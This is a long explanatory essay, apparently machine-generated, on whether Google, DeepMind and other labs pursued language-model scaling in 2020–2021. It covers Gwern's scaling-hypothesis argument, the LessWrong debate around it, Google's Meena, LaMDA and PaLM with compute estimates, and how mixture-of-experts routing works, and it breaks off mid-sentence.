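# Whether Google, DeepMind and other labs took language-model scaling seriously in 2020–2021

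## The 2020 claim that only OpenAI believed in scaling

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next in a very large body of text. The trained model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next token.

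In the late 2010s, researchers began to make language models much bigger. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. OpenAI pushed this hardest. Its GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate sentences, unscramble words or add numbers, though OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for those tasks.

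Google had far more money and computing power than OpenAI. Its parent company, Alphabet, had two AI laboratories: Google Brain, Google's own research group, and DeepMind, a London company that Alphabet ran separately until the two labs merged in 2023. Neither had published anything like GPT-3. In the summer of 2020, some people who write about the risks of advanced AI concluded on a forum that only OpenAI believed in making language models much larger. One reader worried that saying so in public would persuade richer labs to compete and speed up a technology that many on the forum thought dangerous.

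### What OpenAI knew about size, and what GPT-3 cost

OpenAI had reason to expect bigger models to perform better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or computation, following a power law in each over several orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. They also found that a lab with more computation should use most of it for a bigger model and comparatively little for more data.

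A power law has a simple practical meaning: every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same proportion. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics who usually goes by the first name alone, worked through the numbers in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), using the curve that OpenAI had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller siblings:

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9. The curve gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, if the curve held that far. It does not show how useful a fall from 1.73 to 1.24 would be in practice. Gwern raised that question in the essay, answered "I don't know", and knew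 of nobody else who did. Two people could therefore accept the same curve and still disagree about whether a larger model was worth paying for.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a quick way to estimate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations (usually abbreviated as FLOP). This is close to OpenAI's own figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which converts to 3.14 × 10²³.

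Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, at list prices for rented hardware and excluding the research before the final run. That was a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little for a large technology company. OpenAI had earlier estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, so GPT-3 needed only about twice as much as DeepMind had already used.

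Parameter counts are a poorer guide than compute because they can't be compared directly between dense and mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are unused for any given token. Such a model can have several times GPT-3's parameters and still do less arithmetic per token.

### Gwern's explanation for the silence

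The argument began in the comments on *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, which Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, posted on 27 July 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people already have the means to build a transformative AI system but have not noticed. Jones thought the world was in one, and expected GPT-3 to prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger.

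A reader found this puzzling, because Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses, and GPT-2 had caused a public commotion the year before. The reader suggested that Google or DeepMind might already have trained models like GPT-3 in private, since a lab close to a very powerful system would have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

Gwern replied that the labs had no such thing, because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent mainly by being scaled up, without many new inventions. Gwern then worked the reply into *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where most of its readers have seen it.

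The essay is dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but Gwern kept revising it for months. The paragraphs on Google and DeepMind closely follow the July comment and include a remark made "a quarter year on from GPT-3", which means late August. A little further down, Gwern describes the state of the field on 26 October. One footnote is from December, and a bracketed note on whether GPT-3 would start an arms race is from October 2025. The claim about the labs therefore dates from July to October 2020. Treating it as a first reaction to GPT-3 places it about two months too early, which matters for working out what other labs had started by then.

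Gwern argues by elimination. Google Brain and DeepMind had the money, capable people and the hardware, including large clusters of TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks). If they had no results to show, Gwern concludes, they must have lacked the belief that scaling would work.

Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term to spend money on something as speculative as scaling. Gwern acknowledged that the group around the researcher Quoc Le sometimes surprised people, and that Google Brain had built GShard, a very large mixture-of-experts model. But GShard was a translation system, and Gwern supposed that Google Brain had built it mostly in the hope of using something like it in Google Translate.

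DeepMind's case was different because it took a long-term view. Gwern attributed to it a "weak scaling hypothesis", the view that general intelligence requires the right algorithms, which researchers must find one at a time, rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module might be huge and expensive, and DeepMind would pay for scale once somebody had found a design worth scaling up, as it had with the game-playing systems AlphaZero and AlphaStar. On this view, an AI with the general abilities of a rat would be most of the way to a human one, so there was no hurry to start with language. A lab with secure funding and such a long-term plan would not commit all its resources to one enormous text predictor. Gwern attributed the view to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but was less sure about Shane Legg, another founder, who had long expected growing computing power to drive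 AI forward.

OpenAI was in the opposite position. It could not match DeepMind's headcount or financial backing, and would have lost if it had competed on DeepMind's terms. It therefore had little to lose by betting on scale, and if the bet succeeded, the results would attract money for the next, larger model. Gwern wrote that rivals could copy all of this fairly easily if they wished, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

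Gwern discussed the rest of the field more briefly, dismissing Facebook's AI laboratory as uninterested. Gwern was less sure about Chinese companies. Baidu had published an early scaling study in 2017, but easy money for surveillance and online retail seemed to draw effort away from everything else.

Gwern accepted that other labs trained large models but complained that they weren't willing to go as far as OpenAI. The essay's list of "usual suspects" includes Microsoft, NVIDIA, Salesforce and both of Google's labs, and a footnote says that industry was pursuing large models but was content with far smaller ones than OpenAI's. As evidence, Gwern pointed out that by 26 October no other lab had announced a dense model bigger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3.

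I think that silence is weaker evidence than Gwern took it to be, even on the essay's own terms. According to a rule of thumb in another of the essay's footnotes, a newly released research paper trails the best work inside the labs by more than six months. By that rule, a model that Google or DeepMind began in the summer of 2020 would not have been published by October.

Other explanations for the silence had nothing to do with belief. A commenter called bmc doubted that Google had much use for a model like GPT-3, which was probably far more expensive to run than whatever model completed sentences in Gmail. bmc also doubted that many people inside Google could approve spending $15 million. Gwern answered that better representations of web pages and advertisements would be worth billions to a search company. That may well have been right, but it shows only that Google had a motive to build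 such a model, which a large company can overlook for years without holding any theory of intelligence.

### The view that everyone already knew

In August 2020 another LessWrong commenter disputed the claim, arguing that all large companies knew bigger models were better and were already building them as the obvious way to beat the competition. The commenter said NVIDIA had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have trained Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. Each model cost less than $5 million, so companies could justify the expense without a philosophy of scaling. In the commenter's view, OpenAI differed only in treating scale as the explanation of intelligence. This let it jump ahead while the others advanced one paper at a time, but the gap between the two approaches was "at best a handful of years".

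Gwern accepted that the other labs would eventually adopt scaling, but denied that the delay was small. Companies could have used large neural networks for years before 2012, but had not done so despite the obvious commercial advantage. That year, a graduate student's image-recognition program, AlexNet, showed what such networks could do on two consumer graphics cards. If general AI might arrive within a decade or so, a delay of a few years would decide who built it first.

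Gwern and the other commenter disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought OpenAI held an unusual view of what scale was for, and both expected other companies to build larger models in time. They disagreed about whether lacking that view would slow a company down, and by how much. They also disagreed about whether to count GShard, which is not a dense model. Gwern left it out because he thought such a model resembles many shallow ones stuck together and probably does not learn the same things as a dense one, while the other commenter thought it was too impressive to ignore.

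Google Brain's T5 was already evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Released in 2019, T5 was a language model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. A commenter under Jones's post recalled that its developers had named size as a key ingredient of progress. If so, Google Brain had at least noticed that scale works.

### Whether saying so would make it worse

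The worry about publicity arose when a LessWrong user called DragonGod thanked Gwern for the July comment and promised to share it on Reddit and Hacker News. Another reader wasn't sure this was wise, because they thought OpenAI cared more about the public good than a typical AI lab and the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". DragonGod pointed out that the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen had already shared it on Twitter, where it had 126 likes.

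Jones did not think the comment could do much harm. In a reply collected in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, Jones wrote that any technology executive could wonder, without being prompted, why a competitor had a transformative capability and their own company did not. Jones thought it would be surprising if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting over the long-term outlook for AI, and found it odder that OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers, which let everybody see the evidence.

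The next reply was that having an idea is easy but changing a large organisation's direction is hard. The example given was car makers, which could have had the idea of switching to electric cars at any time in the previous fifteen years but had moved slowly. This is a fair point against Jones, but it gives little support to the original worry. If executives already have the idea and fail to act on it, a forum comment repeating it is unlikely to make them act.

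The worry is also hard to reconcile with the comment that provoked it. Gwern had described the rival labs as too set in their ways to admit a mistake before it was too late, and wrote in the essay that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. Publicity was therefore alarming only to readers who thought Gwern was right about what the labs believed but wrong about how stubbornly they believed it. Even then, GPT-3 itself was more likely than the comment to change the labs' minds. The essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that one could be built. OpenAI had already revealed in May, with GPT-3, that scaling worked.

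Jones's own post raised a similar concern. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added it to the site's list of recommended posts after hesitating because it might encourage AI companies to scale up without regard for safety. When Jones asked what had decided him, Habryka answered that the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, that the post had found plenty of readers elsewhere, and that the recommendation would mostly reach people who cared about safety and needed to discuss the problem openly. This was at most an informed guess, since nobody in the thread claimed to know what Google's or DeepMind's leaders were reading or planning.

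### Three questions to ask of each lab

Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "believe in scaling", which covers several kinds of behaviour, so it helps to ask three separate questions about each lab.

A lab has taken scaling seriously as research if it has trained a series of models, from small to large, and measured what improved. Such studies can be cheap. Baidu did one in 2017 but did not go on to build a model like GPT-3.

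Another test is whether a lab used something near GPT-3's training compute, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, on one model. A company can use that much compute across thousands of small experiments without training a single very large model, as OpenAI did. Compute is also a fairer comparison than parameter count, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and its total can be many times larger than the number that determines its training compute. T5 did well on the research question but falls short on this one, because OpenAI estimated its training compute at about a tenth of GPT-3's.

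Signs that a lab's leaders made scaling a priority include a large team, a reserved share of the company's chips, and a plan for the next model before the current one is finished. Outsiders find this the hardest to see, and a big training run does not settle it, since a company may pay for one to show off its hardware or to improve a single product. A group can also make scaling a priority without having the resources for it. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who came together in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, had made scale their whole purpose, but their computing budget was far too small for it.

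Gwern's claim was mainly about priorities, so it could still be true even if Google had built a huge model for translation and then lost interest. A year without announcements from DeepMind would not confirm the claim, since DeepMind could have spent that year training a huge model.

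## Meena and LaMDA: Google's large chatbots

Google had been building very large language models for more than a decade before GPT-3. In 2007 its translation team needed a better way to judge which sentences sounded natural, so Google counted the word sequences in about two trillion words of text. This produced an n-gram model, a table of how often each short sequence of words occurs. To estimate how likely "restaurant" is after "I really like this", the model divides the count of the full five-word sequence by the count of the first four words. Most n-gram models of the time counted sequences of two or three words. Google's went up to five, and its table held about 300 billion entries.

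In *25 years at Google* (2025), Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he made the model fast enough to use. The translation team had won a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, but its system took 12 hours to translate a sentence because it made 100,000 disk lookups for each word. Dean spent two or three months compressing the model's table to fit in the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. Google then found other uses for language models, such as completing what people typed.

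This was scaling to serve a product, much as Gwern later described Google Brain's habits. Nobody involved seems to have thought of it as a route to general intelligence. When Patel asked whether they had expected ever-longer n-grams to become intelligent, Noam Shazeer, a Google engineer who later helped to invent the transformer, answered "Not really". Shazeer changed his mind because of neural language models. He thought that predicting the next word was an easy task to state, that the web supplied almost unlimited training text, and that a system that did the task extremely well would be able to do nearly anything else.

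Dean told Patel that the results of an early Google Brain image network persuaded him to keep making networks larger. Researchers trained it on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats. Dean said the network was probably 50 times bigger than any before it. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 interview with Dean, his working rule was "bigger model, more data, better results", and it held for 15 years.

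Dean and Shazeer gave these accounts after scaling had succeeded, when they could gain credit for having seen its promise early. Shazeer, however, can support his with slides from 2018, which Shazeer (2025) showed again in *Hot Chips Keynote*, a talk at a conference for chip designers. The slides compare two transformers trained on Wikipedia and asked to write an article about Abraham Lincoln. The smaller model, with 33 million parameters, described him as a "voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The larger had 5 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-2 would have a year later, and wrote a plausible politician's biography with many of the facts wrong.

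The slides go on to mock the usual reasons for keeping models small and to work out what a much larger one would need. Training cost rises with the square of the parameter count, Shazeer argued, because a bigger model does more arithmetic on each token and also needs more tokens to fill it. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² operations,

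or 10¹⁷ a second if the run were to finish in a week. That required a supercomputer, and the next slide reads "So build a supercomputer". The sum comes to about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, for a model more than half GPT-3's size. Somebody inside Google had therefore sketched such a model, with its hardware bill, about two years before OpenAI announced one. The slide that brings the talk back to 2025 reads "I Told You So", which suggests that Shazeer did not feel the company had listened.

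Google did carry out part of the plan. Shazeer's slides also promoted Mesh-TensorFlow, software that splits one model across many chips, and Google used it to train T5 in 2019. Colin Raffel, Shazeer and the other developers of T5 also tested how a researcher should use four times as much compute. They compared training the same model for longer, giving it more text at each step, making it two or four times bigger, and combining the answers of several separately trained models. Every option helped, but a bigger model generally gained more than the same model with longer training. A model twice as big trained for twice as long did about as well as one four times as big. The experiment was coarser than OpenAI's scaling laws work, since it tried only a few sizes and fitted no curve, but it addressed the same practical question and came out a few months earlier.

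The final T5 took much less compute to train than its 11 billion parameters might suggest. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, put it at 4.05 × 10²² operations, on 512 TPUs for 20 days. They explain that Google stopped training T5 once its accuracy was good enough, rather than aiming for the highest accuracy possible.

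### Meena

Google's next large language model was a chatbot that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, had started as a side project. Google Brain described it in January 2020, under the name Meena, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020). De Freitas is the first author, under the surname Adiwardana. Most chatbots of the time relied on hand-written rules or on several components joined together. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues asked whether researchers could "simply take an end-to-end model and make it bigger" and concluded that they could.

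Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it on public social media conversations to predict each reply from up to seven earlier messages. The filtered data contained 40 billion words, or 61 billion tokens. Training took 30 days on a full TPU pod, a cluster of 1,024 chips with two processing cores each.

The researchers needed a measure of Meena's conversation that different judges would apply in roughly the same way. They asked paid raters whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to someone who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific. Including specificity stops a bot from scoring well with dull replies.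 A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, but its SSA was only 35%.

The raters judged replies to 1,477 prepared openings and at least 100 free conversations with each chatbot. In the free conversations, people scored 86% and the basic version of Meena scored 72%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%, and Microsoft's DialoGPT, a smaller neural model, scored 48%. Google raised Meena's score to 79% without enlarging the model, by changing how it chose among possible replies and adding a rule against repetition.

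The researchers were more surprised by how closely SSA followed perplexity. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The best version of Meena reached 10.2. Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of layers, training lengths and designs, and found that SSA in free conversation rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, with perplexity explaining 93% of the variation in scores. They inferred that lowering perplexity further might bring SSA to the human level, but warned that the trend might not continue.

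Meena answered Gwern's question of how much a lower loss helps in practice, but only for small talk and on one measure of its quality. Anyone who also read OpenAI's scaling laws, published the same month, could have estimated very roughly how much compute a better chatbot would need. Adiwardana and colleagues thank Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on drafts, so at least one person at OpenAI had seen Google's findings before publication.

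Meena took a lot of compute to train for a model of its size. GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters, but Patterson and colleagues put Meena's training compute at 1.12 × 10²³ operations, a little over a third of GPT-3's. Meena's total was this high because Google ran it through its data 164 times, so the model processed about 10 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as GPT-3.

By OpenAI's scaling laws, Google should have trained a bigger model on fewer tokens. By the usual formula, Meena's compute would have trained a dense model of about 62 billion parameters on the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 used:

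1.12 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰

Google seems to have had an engineering reason for stopping at 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that the parameters took up so much of each core's 16 gigabytes of memory that only eight training examples could fit alongside them. A much bigger model would have had to be split between cores, as Google had already done for T5. Google Brain had the software for a larger model and was willing to use a thousand chips for a month, but nobody had yet combined the two in a dense model close to OpenAI's scale.

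Google could easily afford to train large chatbots. Patterson and colleagues calculate that training Meena took 232 megawatt-hours of electricity, about 0.002% of what Google used in 2019. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 0.01% of that total.

### Shazeer's memo and the refusals to release

In an internal memo, Shazeer predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, people familiar with the memo told the Wall Street Journal. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* (2024) summarises the Journal's report. The idea was awkward for Google, which earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results.

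Google's managers would not let the public use Meena. The team proposed a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, from early 2023, the company's leaders turned this down because the chatbot did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. The article's source is Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020 and co-wrote the paper. Google's spokesman said many reviews had kept the chatbot from wider release over the years, for various reasons.

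Google had reason to be careful. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. In 2018 Google's employees forced the company to give up a military contract, and the AI principles that Meena failed to meet date from that episode.

After the refusal, Google let the project grow. Shazeer joined De Freitas, and the team used more data and computing power and renamed the system LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. As early as 2020, Shazeer and De Freitas looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team tested LaMDA on users' questions, but executives again did not allow a public demonstration.

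In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Shazeer recalled De Freitas calling him in "back in 2019 or 2020" to see a chatbot that De Freitas had built in his spare time. They moved it onto "giant models", and it became an "internal viral sensation at Google". He said they then realised that large companies face too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He did not complain in the interview that Google thought larger models would not work or that it had denied him chips.

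The two left in late 2021 and founded Character, a company that let users talk to invented personalities. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character's technology and bring Shazeer back. By July 2026 he had left again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

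What is known of Meena suggests caution about releasing chatbots much more than doubt about scaling, since Google kept adding computing power to a system it would not release. An executive may fully expect a larger chatbot to be more capable but still refuse to release it because it might insult a customer or invent a fact. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a belief that larger models are a dead end and not worth paying for, because the public sees nothing in either case. Gwern, who judged from published results, took the silence as a sign of that belief.

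The refusal may still have slowed scaling down. Developers of an unreleased chatbot have no sales figures to support a request for more chips. OpenAI, by contrast, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Shazeer tried to make the commercial case in advance in his memo, but managers who had rejected the product had less reason to believe his forecast.

### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

In late 2020 Google's caution about language models became the subject of a public dispute. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. They warned that large models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices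 from huge, unchecked collections of text, and write fluently enough to mislead readers.

Google wanted the paper retracted. Gebru said the company fired her for refusing and for complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Dean, who then ran Google's research division, had to defend the decision and show that the company still cared about responsible AI.

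The quarrel is poor evidence that Google doubted scaling. Gebru and her co-authors objected that pursuing size was harmful and diverted effort from better work, which is different from arguing that bigger models would not perform better. Management's hostility to the paper suggests that large language models already mattered to Google by 2020. It is harder to tell how much they mattered, because a company may suppress criticism of a technology simply to protect its reputation or products that already use it.

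Dean addressed the energy question the following April in a paper he co-authored with Patterson and others. They argued that a widely quoted earlier estimate of the emissions from one Google project was 88 times too high, and that an efficient data centre and a well-chosen design could greatly reduce a model's footprint. They favoured the mixture-of-experts design, which Google had used in GShard and the later Switch Transformer, and did not recommend smaller models as such.

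The affair probably did more to delay a public release. Current and former employees told Fox Business that years of such controversies had left executives wary of what a public AI demonstration might do to Google's reputation and its search business. In May 2021 the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference with two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the examples only days before, after showing the system to Pichai at the last minute. He put LaMDA on the programme only after that late demonstration, which suggests that he had not made the project a priority.

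### LaMDA and PaLM

Google published LaMDA's details in January 2022. The largest version was a dense model with 137 billion parameters, which Google trained for 57.7 days on 1,024 TPUs of the same generation as Meena's. Google put the compute at 3.55 × 10²³ operations, about 13% more than GPT-3's. LaMDA is therefore the first Google chatbot to meet the test of using close to GPT-3's compute on one model.

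The number of tokens LaMDA was trained on is uncertain. Its training dataset contained 1.56 trillion words, and published lists of language models often give 168 billion tokens as the amount used. Dividing the reported compute by six times the parameter count gives about 430 billion. Either way, LaMDA was trained on only part of its dataset, while Meena was trained on a much smaller one 164 times over. Google had moved to OpenAI's way of dividing compute between model size and data.

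Google has not said when the large run began, but a start between late 2020 and the spring of 2021 fits the evidence. In August 2021 Google researchers published experiments in which a model of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, wrote short computer programs. Training must have finished before then, and it took about two months, so it can't have started much later than the spring. Patterson et al. also mention that some colleagues, after reading early drafts of their April 2021 paper, chose a cleaner data centre to train a large language model. They don't name the model, but at least one large run was therefore in preparation around the turn of the year.

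De Freitas was working on Meena well before GPT-3, so GPT-3 was not the reason Google began building large chatbots. He and Shazeer were already trying to put LaMDA into Google Assistant in 2020, presumably in a smaller or earlier form. But the jump from Meena's 2.6 billion parameters to LaMDA's 137 billion probably came after OpenAI had shown what a model of that size could do.

LaMDA's developers also compared versions with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Size alone improved the conversation, but it did much less for safety or whether statements agreed with known sources. Training on human-labelled examples and letting the model look things up improved both. These results offer a technical reason for Google's behaviour. If scale improves fluency faster than accuracy, a company can believe in scaling and still expect a larger chatbot to produce embarrassing answers.

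PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, was a much bigger commitment. It was a dense general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about eight times GPT-3's compute. Google trained it over roughly two months on as many as 6,144 chips of a new generation, TPU v4. It must therefore have started by early February 2022, and the long list of tests in the paper makes a start in late 2021 more likely. It could not have begun much before that year, because Patterson and colleagues wrote in April 2021 that Google was still installing those chips.

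| Model | When it trained | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | September 2019 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 4.05 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Meena | December 2019 | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion, with repeats | 1.12 × 10²³ | 0.36 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | by May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 |
| LaMDA | probably early 2021 | 137 billion | about 430 billion, from its compute | 3.55 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
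| PaLM | probably from late 2021 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |

Google also trained PaLM at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters to measure the effect of size. On many tasks, performance improved much more between the 62-billion-parameter model and the largest one than the gain between the two smaller models would have predicted, and PaLM's developers concluded that the gains from scale had not levelled off. Google Brain had reserved thousands of new chips for two months, so it was clearly treating scale as a priority by then, at least a year after Gwern had described it as too short-sighted to do so.

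### What Google's leaders said later

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has come close to conceding Gwern's point. Speaking at Stanford University, Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, said that Google "for sure messed up" after its researchers published the transformer in 2017. He said the company had not taken the invention seriously enough and had not necessarily invested in "scaling the compute". It had also been "too scared" to show its chatbots to people, he added, because chatbots say dumb things. He credited OpenAI with seeing the opportunity and taking it, which he called "a super smart insight".

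Brin said the underinvestment lasted "a number of years" but did not say when it ended. He left his management post at Alphabet in December 2019, as Meena was finishing training, so he did not see the decisions of 2020 and 2021 from the inside the way Pichai or Dean did. His remarks are strongest as evidence about 2017 to 2019, when Shazeer was asking for a supercomputer.

Brin did not say that Google had lacked the means to scale. It had its own chips and data centres and a long record of research on neural networks. Later in the same talk, he argued that better algorithms had contributed more to progress over the past decade than scaling had, and he compared extra compute to dessert after a main course. So although Brin regrets that Google did not spend more on scale, he does not hold the strong version of the scaling hypothesis.

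Dean gives a more positive account of the same company, presenting Google's work as a steady push towards larger networks from the cat-detecting one onwards. The two men are mostly describing different things, since a research group can keep making its models bigger, as Google Brain did, while the people who control the company's budget give it far less than it could use.

Google and the Justice Department gave different explanations for the unreleased chatbots at the antitrust trial over Google's search business (Alba and Nylen, 2023). Company executives testified that they had moved slowly because the technology was powerful and dangerous. The Justice Department argued that Google had been far ahead and held its technology back for fear of losing its monopoly in search. As evidence, it pointed to how quickly Google released AI tools once Microsoft began to compete. Google announced its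 chatbot Bard, which drew on LaMDA, in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

That speed shows that Google already had a working system, but not why the company had held it back. Google had reason to delay both to protect search and to avoid embarrassment, and ChatGPT's success made delay risky for Google whichever motive had been stronger. The caution had some basis, since Google's preview of Bard contained factual errors. Both sides at the trial assumed that Google had the technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who worked at Google in those years and now runs Microsoft's AI business, goes further and calls LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", in the wording of a headline by Ross Kelly of the technology site ITPro.

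Google's leaders have since behaved differently. Fortune (2026) reports that Brin now works on the Gemini models himself, and that the founders' return has helped secure the resources to train very large models. Dean led the effort to bring all of Google's AI teams together. In 2020 and 2021, Google Brain and DeepMind were still training large language models with separate staff and separate shares of the company's chips. OpenAI had far less computing power in total, but it could use most of it to train one model.

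## GShard and Switch Transformer: Google's sparse models

Google's largest models of 2020 and early 2021 were mixture-of-experts models, also known as sparse models because they use only a small part of the network for each token. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced about a month earlier. Seven months after *GShard*, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described a text model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

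Gwern left sparse models out when comparing the labs. If they are included, Google overtook OpenAI in model size within weeks of GPT-3; otherwise, it published nothing close to GPT-3's size until the second half of 2021. Whether they should count depends on what their extra parameters do.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on the other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or two of them for each token.

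The router starts by scoring the experts. It multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score hᵢ(x) for each of the N experts. It then turns the scores into gate values that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) ÷ [exp(h₁(x)) + … + exp(h_N(x))]

The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate value:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), over the chosen experts only.

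Suppose a token's scores for four experts are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The gate values are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Switch Transformer sends the token only to the first expert and multiplies its output by 0.64. GShard uses the two highest-scoring experts, rescales their gate values to 0.73 and 0.27, and mixes their outputs in those proportions. It also saves computation by sometimes skipping the second expert when its gate value is low, and in this example it would use that expert 54% of the time.

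Left to itself, a router sends most tokens to a few favourite experts. Those experts get nearly all the training, while the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Google's researchers dealt with this in two ways. The first is a limit on how many tokens an expert may take from each batch:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take 125 tokens. If the router sends 140 tokens to the same expert, the layer drops 15. Dropped tokens skip the experts and pass unchanged to the next layer. With a higher capacity factor, the layer drops fewer tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots, because a TPU program must fix every array's size in advance.

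The second is a balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the model's prediction errors. In Switch Transformer it is

α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is that expert's average gate value, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If two experts share the tokens equally, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average gate value of 0.9, it rises to 1.8. Fedus and colleagues found that an α of 0.01 balanced the load quickly without getting in the way of the main task, and their models typically dropped less than 1% of tokens.

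This design separates a model's size from the cost of training it. Take a dense model with 3 billion parameters, 2 billion of them in its feed-forward networks, and replace each of those networks with 64 experts of the same size. Ignoring the router, which is tiny, the new model has

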